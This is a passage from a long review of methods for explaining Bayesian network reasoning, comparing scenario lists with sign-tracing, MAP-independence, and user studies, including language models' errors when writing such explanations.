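| Explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Unrelated ranking | 0 | 0 | 4.85 | 2.53 |
| Perfect agreement | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.50 |

The most relevant explanation and the causal tree did best each time. But for the circuit, their correlations with the written explanations fell just short of statistical significance, and their scores for the ratings were closer to what an unrelated ranking would get than to perfect agreement. The most probable explanation was also at a disadvantage on the circuit, because it ranks only complete stories and most people named just one or two of the four gates. In the second experiment, it could rank only two of the thirteen explanations of the circuit.

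The figures for the trees come from ranking all the stories by each tree's measure. When the trees also had to generate the stories, the causal tree's correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.77. Once a tree has branched on gate A, it cannot produce both of the explanations that people favoured.

These experiments measured which explanations people preferred for why an event had happened. They are good evidence that people do not choose explanations by posterior probability alone, but they don't show that the preferred explanations would help anyone estimate a probability. The gene network suggests the opposite, because someone who hears "the gene and no vaccine" would probably conclude that the patient had missed the vaccine, although the probability of that is only 0.44. This explanation is a good example of Renooij's warning in *Surfing the waves of explanation* that effective explanations are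 not always accurate.

### Questioning the best story

A program that shows the most probable explanation can at least break it into steps that the user can dispute. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) does this for doctors by turning the explanation into a chain. The chain starts from the evidence and repeatedly adds the variable whose value in the explanation is most probable given everything before it.

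In one example, a patient has high blood sugar. The most probable explanation is that the patient has eaten (0.92), does not have diabetes (0.73), and has insulin-producing cells that work well (0.83). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and the product of the three is the probability of the whole story, which Butz gives as 0.55. If the doctor objects that the patient may have diabetes, the program changes that step to diabetes (0.27) and continues with poorly working cells (0.56).

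The new story has a probability of 0.92 × 0.27 × 0.56, or 0.14. A doctor who weighed the two stories, 0.55 and 0.14, would put diabetes at 0.20. This is too low, because the first two steps give a probability of 0.25 that the patient has eaten and has diabetes, and the total probability of diabetes can't be less than that. The program's wording makes the underestimate worse by describing the 0.27 as "very unlikely".

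The method produces too much detail in a larger network. Butz applies it to a breast cancer network of 16 variables, four of them observed, and gets twelve sentences, one for each remaining variable. Breast cancer comes up in the fifth. The chain follows probability rather than cause, so the first sentence gives the absence of a distortion in the breast tissue as the best explanation of the patient's age.

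Instead of waiting for an objection, a program can tell the user which observations would overturn its conclusion. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, defines the idea as follows. A best explanation h\* is MAP-independent of a set of unobserved variables R if

h\* has the highest P(h, r | e) for every combination r of values of R

This means that h\* would remain the most probable hypothesis whatever we learned about those variables. After Harry's sneeze, a cold is slightly more likely than not. Barking alone would not change this, but paw marks would lower the probability of a cold to 0.27, so the conclusion is MAP-independent of the barking but not of the marks. Valero-Leal and colleagues suggest measuring such dependence by the probability of the observations that would reverse the result. Harry has a 37 per cent chance of finding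 paw marks, and telling him "probably a cold, but check the furniture for paw marks" is much more useful than giving him either story alone.

Several variables can together change the conclusion even when none of them does so alone. In an example from Kwisthout, A is false in the best explanation, and observing only B or only E to be true raises the probability of A only to 0.42 or 0.44. Observing both to be true raises it to 0.60 and reverses the conclusion. A program must therefore test sets of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Checking even one set is as hard as MAP in the worst case, although checking a set of a few variables is feasible whenever MAP is.

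Valero-Leal and colleagues speed up the search by skipping any set of variables that contains a smaller set already known to matter. In a car insurance network, with eight candidate variables, this cut the average time from 40 seconds to 9. They also tried the method on two hypothetical hepatitis patients. The network classed one as at high risk of dying, and no result from the remaining tests could change that classification. For the other, who was at low risk, a bilirubin test and a clotting test together were enough to settle the classification.

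*Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations* (Renooij, 2022) presents MAP-independence as a way to tell users how robust a result is. *Extending MAP-independence for Bayesian network explainability* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2022) connects it with stability, the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. However, MAP-independence depends only on which explanation is most probable. Once the paw marks have been observed, barking raises the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45, but the method counts the barking as irrelevant because "no cold" is still more probable. Kwisthout and the 2023 study both leave tests with users to future work.

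### Grave stories and missing ones

A story can be too improbable to affect the totals and still be the one the user most needs to hear. Suppose a network gives a patient's headache three explanations, and we rate the harm of sending the patient home in each case:

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if sent home | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Migraine | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |
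| Bleeding in the brain | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

A list that drops stories with a probability below 10 per cent would leave out the bleeding. Ranking the stories by expected harm, which is probability times severity, puts it first. Henrion and Druzdzel had this kind of ranking in mind when they proposed judging scenarios by expected utility.

A reader who assumes the first story is the most likely would badly misjudge the patient's condition, so it would be safer to keep two lists, one of the stories that account for the probability and one of those that could change the decision. The second list should count only the harm that acting would prevent. The ranking also depends heavily on small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If the chance of bleeding were 0.001, the product would be 1, about the same as for tension.

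A ranked list of stories can include only the causes that are in the network. In Harry's network, only a cold or an allergy can cause sneezing. If we add a leak probability of 0.05 to cover pepper, dust and everything else, the probability of a cold after the sneeze drops from 0.52 to 0.40, and there is a 23 per cent chance that Harry has neither a cold nor an allergy. The original list of four scenarios was complete for that network and its totals were exact, but the error from leaving out these other causes is four times as large as the error from showing only two of the four scenarios.

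An explanation can at least reveal the omission. QIQ's output begins by stating that a cold or an allergy must have caused the sneezing, so someone who has just opened a jar of pepper can object. For the paw marks, which do have a leak, it mentions "another unknown cause". That could be a squirrel, but if Harry then sees one on the sofa, the network has no variable for entering that observation.

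## One question explained both ways

After the dog barks, Harry asks why he should believe he has a cold. The explanation by qualitative belief propagation traces the effect of the barking through the dog, the cat and the allergy to the cold, and ends with the statement that the barking "increases probability of cold". The program QIQ lists stories with and without a cold and gives the result that a cold is "fairly unlikely (p=0.44)".

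Both conclusions are correct, because the barking raised the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45 (0.44 by QIQ's figures), which is still below one half. But the trace doesn't show how probable the cold is, and the list doesn't show that its probability changed.

The trace would have the same wording whether colds were rare or common, because the prior probability of a cold doesn't affect any of the signs. The barking would raise the probability of a cold from 0.04 to 0.09 if only 1 per cent of people in Harry's position had one, and from 0.81 to 0.90 if half of them did.

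QIQ would also print the same list if Harry had heard the dog before he noticed the paw marks. The paw marks would then have come last and lowered belief in the cold.

A user who sees only the trace may therefore conclude that Harry probably has a cold, while one who sees only the list may conclude that the barking is evidence against a cold. The second mistake is especially likely if the user also saw QIQ's output after the first sneeze, which described a cold as "slightly more likely than not". A cold is now described as less likely than that, and the user may attribute the drop to the barking because it is the latest finding, although the paw marks caused it.

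The list also obscures the effect of the barking. QIQ's comparisons include only events whose probabilities differ between stories. Every story now has a dog in it, so the comparisons all leave the dog out, even though its presence has just raised the probability of a cold by 18 percentage points.

### The two methods point by point

Henrion and Druzdzel expected tracing to work well in singly connected networks with strong influences. The table compares the two methods on more points, for a scenario list that includes the total probability for each side, as QIQ's second output does.

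| | Tracing signs | Listing scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change | correct whenever the sign is definite | not shown |
| Level of belief | not shown | exact, from the totals |
| Share of probability in the stories shown | none | 0.99 in Harry's case |
| Learning the value of a hidden variable | reader can predict the direction | reader can estimate the new probability |
| Disregarding an earlier finding | reader can see which steps fail | reader cannot work out the effect |
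| Length | one sentence per link, for every finding and path | at most nine stories per side with a 10 per cent cut-off |
| Several paths to the target | may end in "?" | no special difficulty |
| Findings that conflict | may end in "?" | correct total, but not which finding had which effect |
| Variables with many values | values need an order | any values, but more stories share the probability |
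| Arrows that are not causal | signs still hold, causal wording does not | probabilities still hold, the story does not |

Suppose a cat now walks in. A reader of the list can cross out the story without a cat, which leaves 0.05 for a cold and 0.56 against, and estimate the probability of a cold at 0.05 / 0.61, or 0.08. The network gives 0.11. A reader of the trace can reverse its last two steps and correctly predict that the probability will fall, but cannot tell whether it will fall to 0.40 or to 0.11.

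Suppose instead that Harry saw the furniture in poor light and decides to disregard the paw marks. A careful reader of the trace can tell that the barking then no longer matters. The list of stories doesn't show this, because each story's probability already includes the paw marks. To remove them, the reader would have to divide the probabilities of the stories with a cat by 0.775 and that of the story without one by 0.55, but QIQ doesn't print either number.

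Traces also grow quickly. Explaining all three of Harry's findings takes eight steps: one for the sneezing, three for the paw marks and four for the barking. Each further path from a finding to the target needs its own chain. The cut-off keeps the scenario list short, since at most nine scenarios can each have more than 10 per cent of a side's probability. But if a side consists of eleven equally probable infections, none reaches 10 per cent, and QIQ would group them all as "other less probable" scenarios.

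A short trace can still be hard to follow. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín thought reasoning from one cause to another might be too difficult, so they left it out of their introduction for lay readers. Two of the four steps from barking to cold use this kind of reasoning. Scenarios avoid these steps because each story either includes a cat or doesn't.

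Both methods use causal language, but the probabilities do not depend on it. We could reverse the arrow between cat and allergy, give allergy a prior probability of 0.08, and set the probability of a cat at 1 with an allergy and about 0.02 without one. The network would still give the same probabilities. The third step of the trace would keep its sign and need only new wording, such as "a less probable cat is evidence against an allergy", but the story would now present Harry's allergy as the cause of the cat.

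QIQ avoids this by recording separately whether an arrow is causal. Someone has to supply that information, which can be difficult when an algorithm has learned the network from data. As Babakov and colleagues point out, the arrows in such networks often show only that variables depend on each other. A trace can then use "is evidence for" at every step, but a story depends largely on causes to connect its events.

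### Whether clarity costs accuracy

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* that Bayesian networks trade interpretability for accuracy. Explanations seem to involve a similar trade-off. Henrion and Druzdzel describe QIQ's cut-off as controlling both the length and the precision of an explanation, so a shorter list is also less precise. Whether shortening an explanation makes it less accurate depends on what the program removes.

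Dropping irrelevant variables loses nothing, and merging variables can be just as safe. If the cat causes sneezing directly, as Henrion and Druzdzel suggested, only three stories fit Harry's evidence: a cold without a cat, a cold with a cat, and a cat without a cold. This list is shorter than QIQ's and covers all of the probability. It also gives a better prediction if the cat walks in, because crossing out the first story gives the exact answer, 0.11.

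The merged list leaves out the allergy, though, so readers cannot use it to answer questions about one. If a test showed that Harry was not having an allergic reaction, a cold would be certain, since nothing else in the network could have made him sneeze. Readers can see this easily in QIQ's longer list, where every story without an allergy includes a cold. Merging keeps the present answer exact but leaves readers less able to deal with new evidence.

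Sometimes adding words improves both clarity and fidelity. Sevilla and colleagues offer an "overview" that goes from the findings to the conclusion without the steps in between. For Harry, this might be "the barking makes a cold more probable", which is true but could suggest that dogs have something to do with colds. Adding "because a dog could have left the paw marks" makes the sentence easier to understand and shows what the inference depends on.

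Other ways of shortening an explanation do lose accuracy. Showing one story for each side without the totals can reverse the apparent answer, and treating interacting paths as separate gives wrong probabilities. A program can avoid the first problem by printing the two totals. Avoiding the second makes the explanation longer and harder to follow, because it has to describe how the paths interact.

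An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement, so checking each statement against the network would not reveal the problem. QIQ's scale allows "fairly unlikely" for 0.44, although "less likely than not", which is also on the scale, would have been a better description. In the trace, "increases" is accurate for a rise of any size, but a reader who has followed four steps of reasoning may expect a large one.

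### Using stories and signs together

A simple way to combine the methods is to show the same stories before and after the new finding. With the allergy merged into the cat, the barking changes their probabilities as follows:

| Story | Before the barking | After the barking |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 0.181 | 0.383 |
| Cold and cat | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| Cat, no cold | 0.733 | 0.552 |
| Total for a cold | 0.267 | 0.448 |

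The table shows both the level and the change, and where the change came from. The story with a cold and no cat more than doubled in probability, while both stories with a cat became less probable. It does not show why. For that, the reader needs the second step of the trace, that a dog could have left the paw marks. A complete explanation could then be quite short:

"The probability of a cold has risen from 0.27 to 0.45. The barking shows that there is a dog, which could have left the paw marks, so a cat is now less likely to be the cause of the sneezing. It is still slightly more likely that Harry has an allergy and no cold."

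This also helps when signs conflict. A program that has calculated the target's probability before and after a finding can always report whether it rose or fell, instead of "?". It needs the signs only to explain the steps.

Nyberg and colleagues combine direction with size in another way. They measure a finding's contribution by how much it changes the target's probability when all the other findings are already known, and they list the findings from largest contribution to smallest. In one of their invented networks, a patient's use of a sunscreen raises the probability of a skin disease by 28 percentage points. A user who asks for details learns that the sunscreen adds 32 points by making a visit to a certain beach more probable, and that its direct effect subtracts 4.

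By this measure, the sneezing contributes 37 points to Harry's cold, the barking 18 and the paw marks −7. These figures do not add up to the total rise of 37 points, because the effect of the barking depends on the paw marks. Nyberg and colleagues handle such cases by describing what a finding would contribute on its own, how the other findings change the situation, and what it contributes given them. Harry would learn that the barking alone would not change the probability of a cold, that the paw marks could have come from a cat or a dog, and that the barking therefore adds 18 points. This explains the dependence more clearly than either of the 1990 methods does.

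Describing every arrow on a path and every interaction also takes a lot of text. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that this scales poorly, and they recommend the design only for small networks. Some systems already reduce the text by giving details only on request. Hennessy and colleagues describe BARD, a system that helps groups build networks together. It first reports how the evidence has changed the probabilities. Users can then ask how reliable the sources are and how each item of evidence affects each hypothesis. Kyrimi and colleagues' incremental method similarly starts with the important findings and then shows the variables that connect them to the target.

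A user may read only the first line of an explanation, so such a system has to choose that line carefully. "0.45, up from 0.27" is a better start than either number alone because it prevents both of the mistakes Harry could make. The stories and the trace can follow for users who want the reasons.

### Language models as writers

Most programs write explanations by filling in fixed sentence patterns. Hennessy and colleagues note that these patterns are rigid and usually in the present tense, which can confuse readers when the findings come from different times. Language models write more fluently and can answer follow-up questions, but they can introduce errors, and few studies have tested them on this task.

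In the most detailed one, published in August 2026, Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, asked the language model GPT-5.4 to explain how strongly a piece of evidence supports guilt over innocence. The measure was the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the evidence given guilt divided by that given innocence. In one condition, the model received the complete network and had to do the calculation itself. Keppens ran this 100 times for each of four small networks:

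| Network | Variables | Correct ratio | Wrong results in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace left on a victim | 4 | 37.06 | none beyond small variations |
| Suspected arson | 8 | 1.006 | none beyond small variations |
| Traces on both victim and suspect | 14 | 18.07 | nearly half, at about 390 |
| Earlier convictions after an acquittal | 5 | 0.66 | 4, at about 1.21 |

In the third network, investigators had already found a trace from the victim on the suspect. That finding makes contact between the two more likely even if the suspect is innocent, so a second trace, from the suspect on the victim, adds less than it would alone. In nearly half of the runs, GPT-5.4 ignored the earlier finding and gave the ratio for the second trace alone. One typical explanation supported this wrong ratio with the plausible but false claim that the earlier finding made no difference in this network.

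The errors in the fourth network were rarer, but they reversed the conclusion, because a ratio above 1 supports guilt and a ratio below 1 supports innocence. Keppens could not find the cause. The model had taken the acquittal into account in all 100 runs.

When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and the ratio, and told the model not to recalculate them, every figure was correct. The explanations also became shorter. For the fourth network, the average length fell from 818 words to 387. A stronger language model might make fewer mistakes without being given these figures, but there is little reason to have it redo a calculation the network has already done exactly.

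Correct numbers did not always lead to a good explanation. For the fourth network, the model first wrote only that earlier convictions were less probable if the defendant was guilty (0.11) than if innocent (0.17). This is true but does not explain the surprising result. After Keppens added information about how belief passes between neighbouring variables, the model often described the mechanism, which is a case of explaining away. An acquitted person must have been charged with something. If the person was guilty, hard evidence probably led to the charge. If the person was innocent, there was probably little hard evidence, so earlier convictions become a more likely reason for the charge.

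A language model therefore seems to need the same two things as Harry, the calculated level and an explanation of how the evidence produced it. But Keppens counted errors only in the figures and judged the reasons from selected examples, so we do not know how often the reasons were wrong. The study also did not involve any users.

The prototype in *Extending Bayesian Networks with Large Language Models for Interactive Semantic Explanations* (2025) divides the work in a similar way for dementia diagnosis. An existing algorithm generates an explanation, and a language model answers the user's questions using that explanation and notes on what the variables mean.

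A language model can still make errors when it is given correct results. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, added an assistant based on ChatGPT-4 to a network about French bread-making, to summarise the results of statistical tests and other operations on the network. The three modellers and one bread-making expert who tried the system found the answers far too long, and one participant noticed inconsistencies when the assistant went into detail about the variables. The quality of the answers also depended on how the prompt described the network and on whether the variables had English or French names.

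In one of its answers, the wording adds a claim that the network does not support. A test had found that the colour and thickness of bread are related even when we know how crispy it is. The assistant reported this correctly, but then warned that adjusting the process to change the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. The test does not show this, because something else, such as the baking time, could affect both, and a baker might be able to change the colour without changing the thickness. Twitchell and colleagues criticise the answer for its length but do not mention this problem.

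Nyberg and colleagues also see language models as the natural next step, but warn that the models' answers need checking. A program could do some of this checking by comparing every number and every "more likely" or "less likely" in the text with the network's results. Both kinds of check are necessary. Checking directions would have caught the ratio of 1.21 in Keppens's study but not the ratio of 390, which supports guilt, as the correct value of 18 does. Neither check would have caught the advice about bread, because it contains no number or change in probability, only an unsupported claim about cause and effect.

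## What tests with users have found

In 1990, Druzdzel and Henrion compared their two methods of explanation, scenarios and belief propagation. According to a dissertation by Šutovský, whose examining committee included Druzdzel, people practised using a decision support system with one of the two kinds of explanation or with none. Those who had scenarios improved their understanding of the system's reasoning more than those who had no explanations. They did not differ significantly from those who had explanations based on belief propagation.

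This is the most direct evidence for choosing between the two methods, but it is limited. Šutovský calls the experiment preliminary and does not report how many people took part, how large the improvement was or how Druzdzel and Henrion measured it. It is also unclear from the summary whether belief propagation was better than no explanation.

A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between two methods, even when one is clearly better. With 20 people in each group, the difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A difference that large means the average member of the better group outscores about 82 per cent of the other group.

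Later researchers tested other explanation systems. Some gave people problems with correct answers, while others asked for their opinions of the explanations. The two kinds of results do not always agree, as an early study of doctors shows.

### Diagnoses with and without explanations

Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether INSITE, the program that picks out influential findings and paths, improves medical decisions. Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students assessed ten short cases of patients around the time of surgery. For each case they got a description and nine monitor readings, and wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM, the 37-variable anaesthesia network, and answered the same questions again. Each participant had INSITE's explanations for half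 of the cases and only ALARM's probabilities for the other half. This gave 65 assessments of each kind:

| After consulting the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| At least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| More confident | 19 | 31 |
| Less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
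| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses and did much less to remove wrong diagnoses they had already made. Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of 0.01 for the growing share of wrong diagnoses and 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses, but these match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests on the same counts give about 0.03 and 0.06. The tests also treat the 130 assessments as independent, although only 13 people made them.

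The confidence figures come from an anaesthetist who had not worked on either program and who judged people's confidence from the actions they planned. A simpler measure, based on whether people chose to keep monitoring, look for more information or treat the patient, showed no significant difference.

People did not rate the advice as more helpful when it came with explanations, even though the explanations protected them from errors. With explanations, they also criticised ALARM's model more often, although the model was the same in both conditions and had ranked the correct diagnosis first in every case. Suermondt and Cooper count this difference as significant at p = 0.10, which is weaker than the usual standard. If the difference is real, it favours the explanations, because they let people see how much the network leaves out.

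Since ALARM was always right, agreeing with it always counted as an improvement. A merely persuasive explanation would have raised the scores as much as one that people understood. Suermondt and Cooper acknowledge this and ask whether explanations would help people reject wrong advice or make them falsely confident in it.

Šutovský adapted their design to include wrong advice. The 22 participants, nearly all of them students, looked at 16 simulated records of patients arriving at emergency departments over 11 days. For each record they estimated the probability of a disease outbreak, named the disease, estimated how many patients had it and stated how confident they were. They then saw a network's conclusions, with or without an explanation that pointed to the groups of patients whose symptoms best supported the diagnosis. For two records, the conclusions came from a network that Šutovský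 had deliberately given wrong symptom probabilities for one disease. Participants could look up the correct probabilities at any time, so an explanation could help them notice that the network's conclusions conflicted with those probabilities.

This design can distinguish explanations that help users understand from those that only persuade them. Both kinds would raise accuracy when the advice is right, but a merely persuasive explanation would lower it when the advice is wrong. However, the advice was wrong in only two cases, so the 22 participants made 44 assessments of wrong advice, about half of them with explanations. That is enough to detect only a large effect.

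### Four explanations of one death

The work described above does not compare different kinds of explanation. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, came closest to repeating the 1990 comparison with modern methods. They asked 20 people from various professions to interpret several explanations of the same network. Three said they had basic knowledge of Bayesian networks, nine had only heard of them, and eight had never heard of them.

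Butz and colleagues wanted to improve explanations for medicine, but they chose a subject that anyone could follow, the death of Mark. They used the network that Vlek and colleagues had built for this case. To keep people interested, they turned the survey into a detective game. In Butz's thesis, which describes the survey in more detail, the participant is the leading detective and knows that Jane and Mark were at the scene, that Jane has testified to having a knife, and that Mark's body has stab wounds. The detective's assistants then hand over notes in five formats:

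- Vlek and colleagues' scenarios, with ratings of how strongly the evidence supports each one;
- the arguments of Timmer and colleagues, drawn as a tree that leads from the evidence to the conclusion;
- a table from an early version of Kyrimi's incremental method, which lists the important findings, then the variables that carry their influence, then the effect on those variables;
- Butz's chain of sentences about the most probable explanation;
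- the plain network, presented as if it were another explanation.

Participants described in their own words what they made of each format, and compared the formats at the end. Two researchers separately sorted the answers by whether the participant had reached a conclusion and whether they had doubts about it.

The scenarios did best on this measure, with 12 people reaching a conclusion without doubts. The table did worst, with 13 people unable to draw any conclusion from it. It also received the most votes for most confusing format, with 11, followed by Butz's sentences with 8. The scenarios and the plain network led the vote for easiest format with 11 votes, though it is unclear from the paper whether that means 11 each or 11 in total. Eleven people chose the plain network as the format that gave the most insight, 4 chose the scenarios and 3 chose the sentences.

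This appears to support Henrion and Druzdzel's belief in stories. Participants also mentioned scenarios 13 times, and not only when discussing the scenario format, which Butz and colleagues take as a sign that people like to think in scenarios. But the participants may have picked up the word from the survey. In the introduction given in Butz's thesis, the detective's team had "compiled the facts into different scenarios with different representations".

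The choice of network also favoured the scenarios, as Butz and colleagues admit. Vlek and colleagues had built it from stories, with one variable standing for each scenario. Their format can present such a variable as a story, but the other formats have to treat it as one more step in a chain of reasoning. The ranking might have been different for a network with no stories built in, such as one about a patient's blood pressure.

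Many of the complaints were about notation and had little to do with the form of reasoning. People asked nine times what the percentages meant, seven times about the arrows and how the diagrams came about, and six times about the colours. Five comments were about the label "infinite" in the argument tree, which people could not tell apart from "certain". Butz and colleagues also had to write an explanation of the table's "levels" before they could use the format. The scenarios may have done best partly because they were easier to read, and a better-designed table or tree might have narrowed the gap.

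Explanations written in ordinary sentences could still confuse users. Six comments described the language of Butz's format as unnatural and confusing, and two people found its text too long, although four voted the format the easiest to understand. Butz and colleagues conclude that most people do best with a diagram and a short, precise text.

The survey's greatest limitation is that it did not check whether participants' conclusions were right. Butz and colleagues state that they measured people's perception of the formats, not their actual understanding. The aim defined in the thesis is likewise to find out whether people say they understand, whether or not they do. A journal article on the research, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also describes it as a study of perceived understanding. Nyberg and colleagues later cited that article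 as a comparison of users' performance, which overstates what the study measured.

Users' confidence is a poor measure of their accuracy, particularly with scenarios. In the jury experiment on story order, the students who heard both sides as stories were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Vlek and colleagues' format can also encourage misplaced certainty, because the same finding may count as support for every scenario, as the DNA match did in the Dutch case. Someone who noticed that support only in the scenario about guilt could become more certain of guilt than the evidence justifies.

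The sample was also small. If we treat the participants as a random sample, 12 people out of 20 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The survey is some evidence that people feel comfortable with scenarios. It does not show how scenarios compare with qualitative belief propagation, because none of the formats traced signs from variable to variable. The argument tree and the last part of the table came closest, but both were hard to read for other reasons.

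### Ratings of factor arguments

Sevilla and colleagues also relied on opinions to evaluate their factor arguments, which describe separate paths from the evidence to the target. They recruited 25 people with backgrounds in computer science and engineering from their own professional network, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The participants did not know which method the researchers had designed. Each saw two cases from the small lung disease network, explained in three ways. The plain version gave only the change in the target's probability, with pictures of the network before and after the evidence. The incremental method sorted the findings into those for and against the change, and the third version used the factor arguments.

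| | Plain | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probabilities changed (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the best help in understanding the reasoning | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The factor arguments did statistically significantly better on the second question, but they were not rated significantly easier to follow than the plain version. That is a respectable result, because the plain version had no reasoning to follow. The significance tests are somewhat too favourable because most participants gave two sets of answers.

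The incremental method may have scored low partly because of a fault in its text. In the example that Sevilla and colleagues print, the patient has an abnormal X-ray and is not short of breath. According to the text, the probability of having neither tuberculosis nor cancer has fallen by 23.9 points, to 69.6 per cent. The text lists no significant finding that supports this fall, and one, the absence of breathlessness, that does not. The fall came from the abnormal X-ray, which the list leaves out, so nobody could have understood the change from the list. The fault may lie in the method or in the version that Sevilla and colleagues used. Some participants complained that they could not see why the explanation disregarded some of the evidence.

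Some participants found the step-by-step text excessive, while others found the details useful. When Sevilla and colleagues asked which formats would work well together, 19 of 36 votes went to the factor arguments combined with the plain version. Those who chose this combination evidently wanted to see both the overall change in probability and the steps that led to it.

Three of the same researchers then tested factor arguments with a wider audience. Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 members of the public, most with little experience of Bayesian networks, and first gave them a short introduction and a five-question quiz. 85 per cent correctly answered whether an abnormal X-ray could change belief in its possible causes, against the direction of the arrows. Only 65 per cent could identify an example of a variable in the network.

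Babakov and colleagues take the quiz results as a sign that the public can engage with Bayesian networks. But they excluded the 25 people who scored below four out of five and 11 who answered too quickly or carelessly. The ratings come only from the remaining 88 people, who had already grasped the basics.

Each participant saw one of two cases about a car accident. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. This evidence raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants first rated the prediction without an explanation. Most found it clear, but most also wanted an explanation. They then read the factor arguments, and most agreed strongly that these helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

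Babakov and colleagues conclude that the explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but they report no significance test, and the study's design cannot support the conclusion. Every participant gave ratings before and after seeing the explanation, and there was no control group without one. The statements they rated also changed, from whether "the prediction is clear" to whether the explanation of the reasoning was clear, so the two sets of ratings do not measure the same thing. More trust would be an improvement only if the network were trustworthy, which the study did not test.

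The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several people noticed that the words did not match the picture. One argument ended with the claim that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage, while the picture beside it showed that likelihood more than quadrupling. Both were correct, because the text described a single path and the picture showed the effect of all the evidence. But readers could not tell how much each path had added, and they asked for numbers at each step.

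Others, including people with no training in probability, asked why the network had given "no damage" a probability of 73 per cent before any evidence was entered. Neither factor arguments nor a trace of signs explains where that starting probability came from.

### Podunk Beach

Nyberg and colleagues set people questions with right and wrong answers. One of their two test networks concerns Dermascare, an invented skin disease that people may catch at Podunk Beach:

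beach → Dermascare ← sunscreen ← beach

beach → ice cream

Dermascare → bruising

Dermascare → peeling ← mutation

It has seven variables, as many as Harry's network. "Beach" at the start and end of the first line is the same variable. The patient has used the sunscreen, inherited the mutation, and has persistent peeling but no visible bruising.

When the other three findings are already known, the sunscreen adds 28 percentage points to the probability of Dermascare, +32 through the beach and −4 directly. These figures do not depend on the order in which the findings arrived. Nyberg and colleagues separate the paths by comparing the finding's effect with and without particular arrows. The two paths show that using the sunscreen indicates a higher risk but does not cause it. A user who saw only the total might stop using the sunscreen, which in this network would slightly increase the risk.

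The text describes these numbers in words, saying that the path through the beach "greatly increases" the probability of Dermascare and the direct path "slightly reduces" it. It also explains in words that peeling is strong evidence of Dermascare until we learn that the patient has the mutation, which could have caused the peeling by itself. This effect is called explaining away. A visual version gives nearly the same information with coloured arrows and animations.

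Nyberg and colleagues recruited their participants online in the United Kingdom. Participants first worked through a tutorial, and 55 dropped out, ran out of time or answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned the remaining 124 to four groups of about equal size, which saw the network with the verbal explanations, the visual ones, both or neither. Participants earned 25p for each correct answer. Each network had two versions with different correct answers, to keep people from succeeding by common sense. In one version of Podunk, the path through the beach matters more, and in the other the direct path does.

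All three kinds of explanation helped with three types of question. Some asked which finding would most increase the probability of the disease. Others concerned common effects, such as how much the peeling would matter if we didn't know about the mutation. The path questions asked what each route contributed. The table gives the odds ratio for each group, meaning its odds of a correct answer divided by the odds in the group without explanations. In brackets is the chance of a correct answer for someone who would have had a 50 per cent chance without explanations:

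| Type of question | Verbal | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 10.1 (91%) | 5.6 (85%) | 13.5 (93%) |
| Common effects | 3.9 (79%) | 2.7 (73%) | 5.2 (84%) |
| Paths | 4.1 (81%) | 4.6 (82%) | 9.1 (90%) |

These are large effects. The explanations made no detectable difference on control questions that people could answer from the story alone, so the gains are unlikely to come from more able participants in the explanation groups. People who saw both the verbal and visual versions did significantly better on questions about findings than those who saw only the visual one. Nyberg and colleagues also report that they did significantly better on questions about paths than those who saw only the verbal one, but the p-value in their appendix is 0.075, so that advantage is less certain.

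Gains were smallest on common effects, where people reasoning without help also go wrong. Even so, these results are some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people with explaining away. The verbal version resembles a trace of signs but also gives the size of each change, which helps readers who tend to adjust their beliefs too little.

Much of this gain came from participants looking up the answer. The correct option for a path question was "greatly increases", and the explanation contained those words. Nyberg and colleagues point out that this gave the verbal version an advantage, since the questions were also verbal. Finding information in an explanation is useful, and the group with only the network often could not work that information out. But applying the explanation to something new is a greater achievement.

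Three questions tested that ability. One asked what would happen to the probability of Dermascare if we also learned that the patient had eaten the ice cream. It would rise, because the story made clear that people buy the ice cream at the beach, and the explanation showed that a visit to the beach makes the disease more likely. The explanation did not mention the effect of learning about the ice cream. None of the three kinds of explanation significantly improved people's answers to such questions.

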